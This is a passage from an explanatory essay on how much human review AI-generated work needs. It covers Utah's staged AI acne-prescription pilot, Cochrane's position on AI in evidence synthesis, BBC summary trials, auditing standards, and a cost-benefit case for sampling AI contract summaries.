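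On 5 October 2026, another company, Nolla Health, began a one-year pilot in which AI issues first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Patients answer questions and upload photographs of their face, and the AI can prescribe only treatments that go on the skin. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the company's plan to reduce the checks.

| Stage | Patients | Review by doctors | Minimum length |
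|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two doctors independently approve every prescription beforehand | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A doctor reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation | None given |

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. But a short pilot can prove little. If the AI's true rate of agreement were 91%, it would still reach 95% by luck in about one in ten groups of 100 prescriptions. The result also depends on how agreement is defined. Doctronic's first figure of 91% would miss the target, while its second figure of 97% would meet it.

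The safety target is weaker still. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could be as high as 3%. If none of 500 does, it could still be about 0.6%. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that Nolla had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Those tests could reveal many wrong decisions, but probably not what happens when real patients use the drugs for weeks.

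The value of each check falls from stage to stage. If each of the two doctors in stage 1 caught 80% of bad prescriptions, and their misses were unrelated, only 4% would get past both. In stage 2, a patient may use an unsuitable cream for several days before a doctor sees the case, so the check prevents less harm. In stage 3, most individual mistakes will go unreviewed unless the patient reports a problem.

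Suppose the AI issues 200 prescriptions in a month and doctors review 20. If the error rate has risen to 5%, the sample still has a 36% chance of containing no errors. Several months of samples would make the problem much harder to miss, but patients would be using the prescriptions in the meantime.

Light checking is easier to defend for acne than for many other conditions. Nolla calls acne treatment "well understood, low risk", and the restriction to skin treatments limits the possible harm. Checking also takes up doctors' time. Zaid Fadul, the company's chief medical adviser, told KSL that dermatologists could spend more of that time on melanoma, though the company benefits if the state accepts his argument. Renewing a heart drug involves no new diagnosis, but a mistake could do much more harm.

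### Systematic reviews

A systematic review gathers and assesses the studies on a question, usually with strict rules for which ones to include. Doctors and governments often rely on its conclusion without reading the studies, much as people rely on a summary.

In November 2025, Cochrane, a leading producer of medical reviews, and three partner organisations published a joint position on AI. Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* that people should oversee any use of AI in a review, and that the review's authors remain responsible for the result and for the decision to use AI. A summary of the position in *AI Use in Evidence Synthesis*, from the library of the medical college NYMC, adds that authors must be able to show that AI won't compromise their review.

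This puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to save time. Authors who use AI to sort abstracts, for example, would need evidence that it finds a high share of the relevant studies. A low rate of wrong rejections wouldn't be enough, as the earlier example showed.

The position also requires authors to report any AI that makes or suggests judgements, such as whether a trial was well designed. Readers can then decide how far to trust those judgements. The organisations support the RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis) recommendations and want developers to follow them so that authors have public information about whether a tool is suitable.

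The key messages don't specify how many abstracts or judgements people must check. This lets authors adjust the checking to the task, but two teams could both claim human oversight after checking very different amounts.

### Newsrooms

The BBC's editorial guidance requires active human oversight and approval when staff use AI to make content, with the level of oversight depending on the use. In June 2025, the BBC began testing AI-written "At a glance" summaries, which are short bulleted lists on some news articles. A journalist generates each summary with an approved prompt, then reviews and edits it before publication.

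In another trial, AI rewrote stories from local reporters in the BBC's style. A senior journalist then checked every story before publication.

The cost rule may explain why these trials required checking every summary rather than a sample. A news article takes only a few minutes to read, so comparing it with a short summary is quick. An error may mislead thousands of readers, and a correction won't reach all of them. Checking every summary is therefore reasonable even if the tool rarely makes mistakes.

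Neither check is likely to catch errors in the original reporting. An editor who wasn't at a council meeting, for example, has to trust the reporter's account.

### Auditors

An auditor examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are fair. Some of the figures depend on knowledge that few auditors have. For example, the value of a mining company depends on how much ore is in the ground, so the auditor may hire a geologist to assess the company's estimate.

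International Standard on Auditing 620, *Using the Work of an Auditor's Expert*, sets out what an auditor must check when using the work of an expert in another field, such as a geologist. The auditor remains solely responsible for the audit opinion and can't blame the expert if it is wrong. The standard was written for human experts, but people who use AI outside their own field face the same problem.

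The auditor has to assess whether the expert is competent, capable and objective, which overlaps with Goldman's criteria for choosing between experts. They also have to understand the field well enough to agree on the work and judge whether it is adequate. For the geologist's report, this means asking whether:

- the conclusions are reasonable and fit the other evidence, such as the mine's production records;
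- the main assumptions and methods make sense;
- the data behind the estimate are relevant, complete and accurate.

An auditor can do much of this without being able to repeat the geologist's calculations. For instance, they could notice that the report covers only nine of the company's ten mines. If the work is inadequate, the auditor must arrange for more or carry out further checks.

Under the standard, the amount of checking depends on the risk of a serious error in the accounts, the importance of the expert's work and the auditor's previous experience with that expert. The standard also sets a minimum level of competence, which an auditor who understands nothing about the field can't meet by reading the report more carefully.

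The comparison with AI is imperfect. An auditor can ask a geologist about financial ties to the mine and expect similar work from the same person next year, whereas an AI model may change between jobs and its developer may not reveal how it was trained. But tests of the data and of consistency with other evidence work just as well on an AI-written summary.

### What changes the amount of checking

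The rules respond to stakes, track record and competence in different ways.

| Rule | Stakes | Track record | Competence of the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA opinion, contract summaries | The amount depends on the task | A successful test can reduce checking | The lawyer must be competent to handle the matter |
| US federal court filings | What counts as a reasonable inquiry depends on the circumstances | A good record doesn't remove the duty | The person presenting the document is responsible, lawyer or not |
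| FDA test | Software for urgent decisions fails | Developers should report results from clinical studies | The explanation must suit the professional who uses it |
| Utah acne pilot | AI can prescribe only skin treatments, and doctors review all cases with side effects | Meeting the targets reduces checking | Licensed doctors do the reviews |
| Cochrane and partners | Authors must report any AI that makes or suggests judgements | Authors must show that AI won't compromise the review | Authors remain responsible |
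| BBC trials | Oversight must suit the use | Journalists check every item | A senior journalist checks rewritten stories |
| Auditing standard | Greater risk requires more checking | Experience with the expert affects the amount | The auditor must understand the field well enough to judge the work |

A good track record can reduce the checking required for contract summaries, Utah's prescriptions and experts' work in audits. These areas involve many similar jobs, so people can compare early results with later ones. The rules for court filings and the BBC's trials require someone to check each document before others rely on it.

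Only the Utah pilots use precise numbers. The others rely on words like "appropriate", which can cover situations nobody foresaw but make it hard for a professional to know when they have done enough. A lawyer who tests 20 contracts and one who tests 200 could both say they followed the ABA's advice, though the second has about ten times as much evidence.

### Whether checking removes the benefit

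One objection is that these duties defeat the purpose of a summary. If a lawyer has to read a 60-page contract to check a one-page summary, they might as well skip the summary. The same applies to a doctor who reads every trial behind a recommendation.

People who favour risk-based checking reply that it's possible to check only some of the output. Suppose a lawyer has summaries of 500 contracts, and comparing each with its contract takes half an hour and costs $100. Checking them all would take 250 hours and cost $50,000. An error could cost $10,000 in each of 40 summaries and $500 in each of the other 460.

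The lawyer could check the summaries of all 40 large contracts and a random 60 of the small ones, which would take 50 hours and cost $10,000. If those 60 summaries contain no material errors, the error rate for small contracts is probably below 5%, so fewer than about 20 of the remaining 400 summaries are likely to be wrong. Checking those 400 would cost another $40,000 and, if the lawyer caught 80% of the errors, prevent at most about $8,000 in losses.

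If 6 of the 60 turn out to be wrong, the lawyer should change the plan. The estimated error rate is now 10%, and a full check pays for itself when an error would cost more than $1,250 instead of $2,500. A full check still isn't worthwhile for the $500 contracts, but the lawyer might look up the most important clauses in each or find a better tool.

This reply works best for a large collection of similar documents, most of which carry small risks. It helps less with a single important document, because a tool's average error rate doesn't show whether a particular summary is bad. A patient choosing between two operations, for example, has good reason to want a specialist to read the full reports. The summary can still show the specialist where to start, but it may save little time.

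Building the record also takes more labor than the work it will later replace. In the first stage of Utah's acne pilot, two doctors check each prescription that one doctor could have written, so any saving has to come later, from prescriptions that no doctor reviews. Similarly, the lawyer's client saves $40,000 by accepting that some of the 400 unchecked summaries may be wrong. The client bears that risk, so the lawyer should ask the client before taking it.
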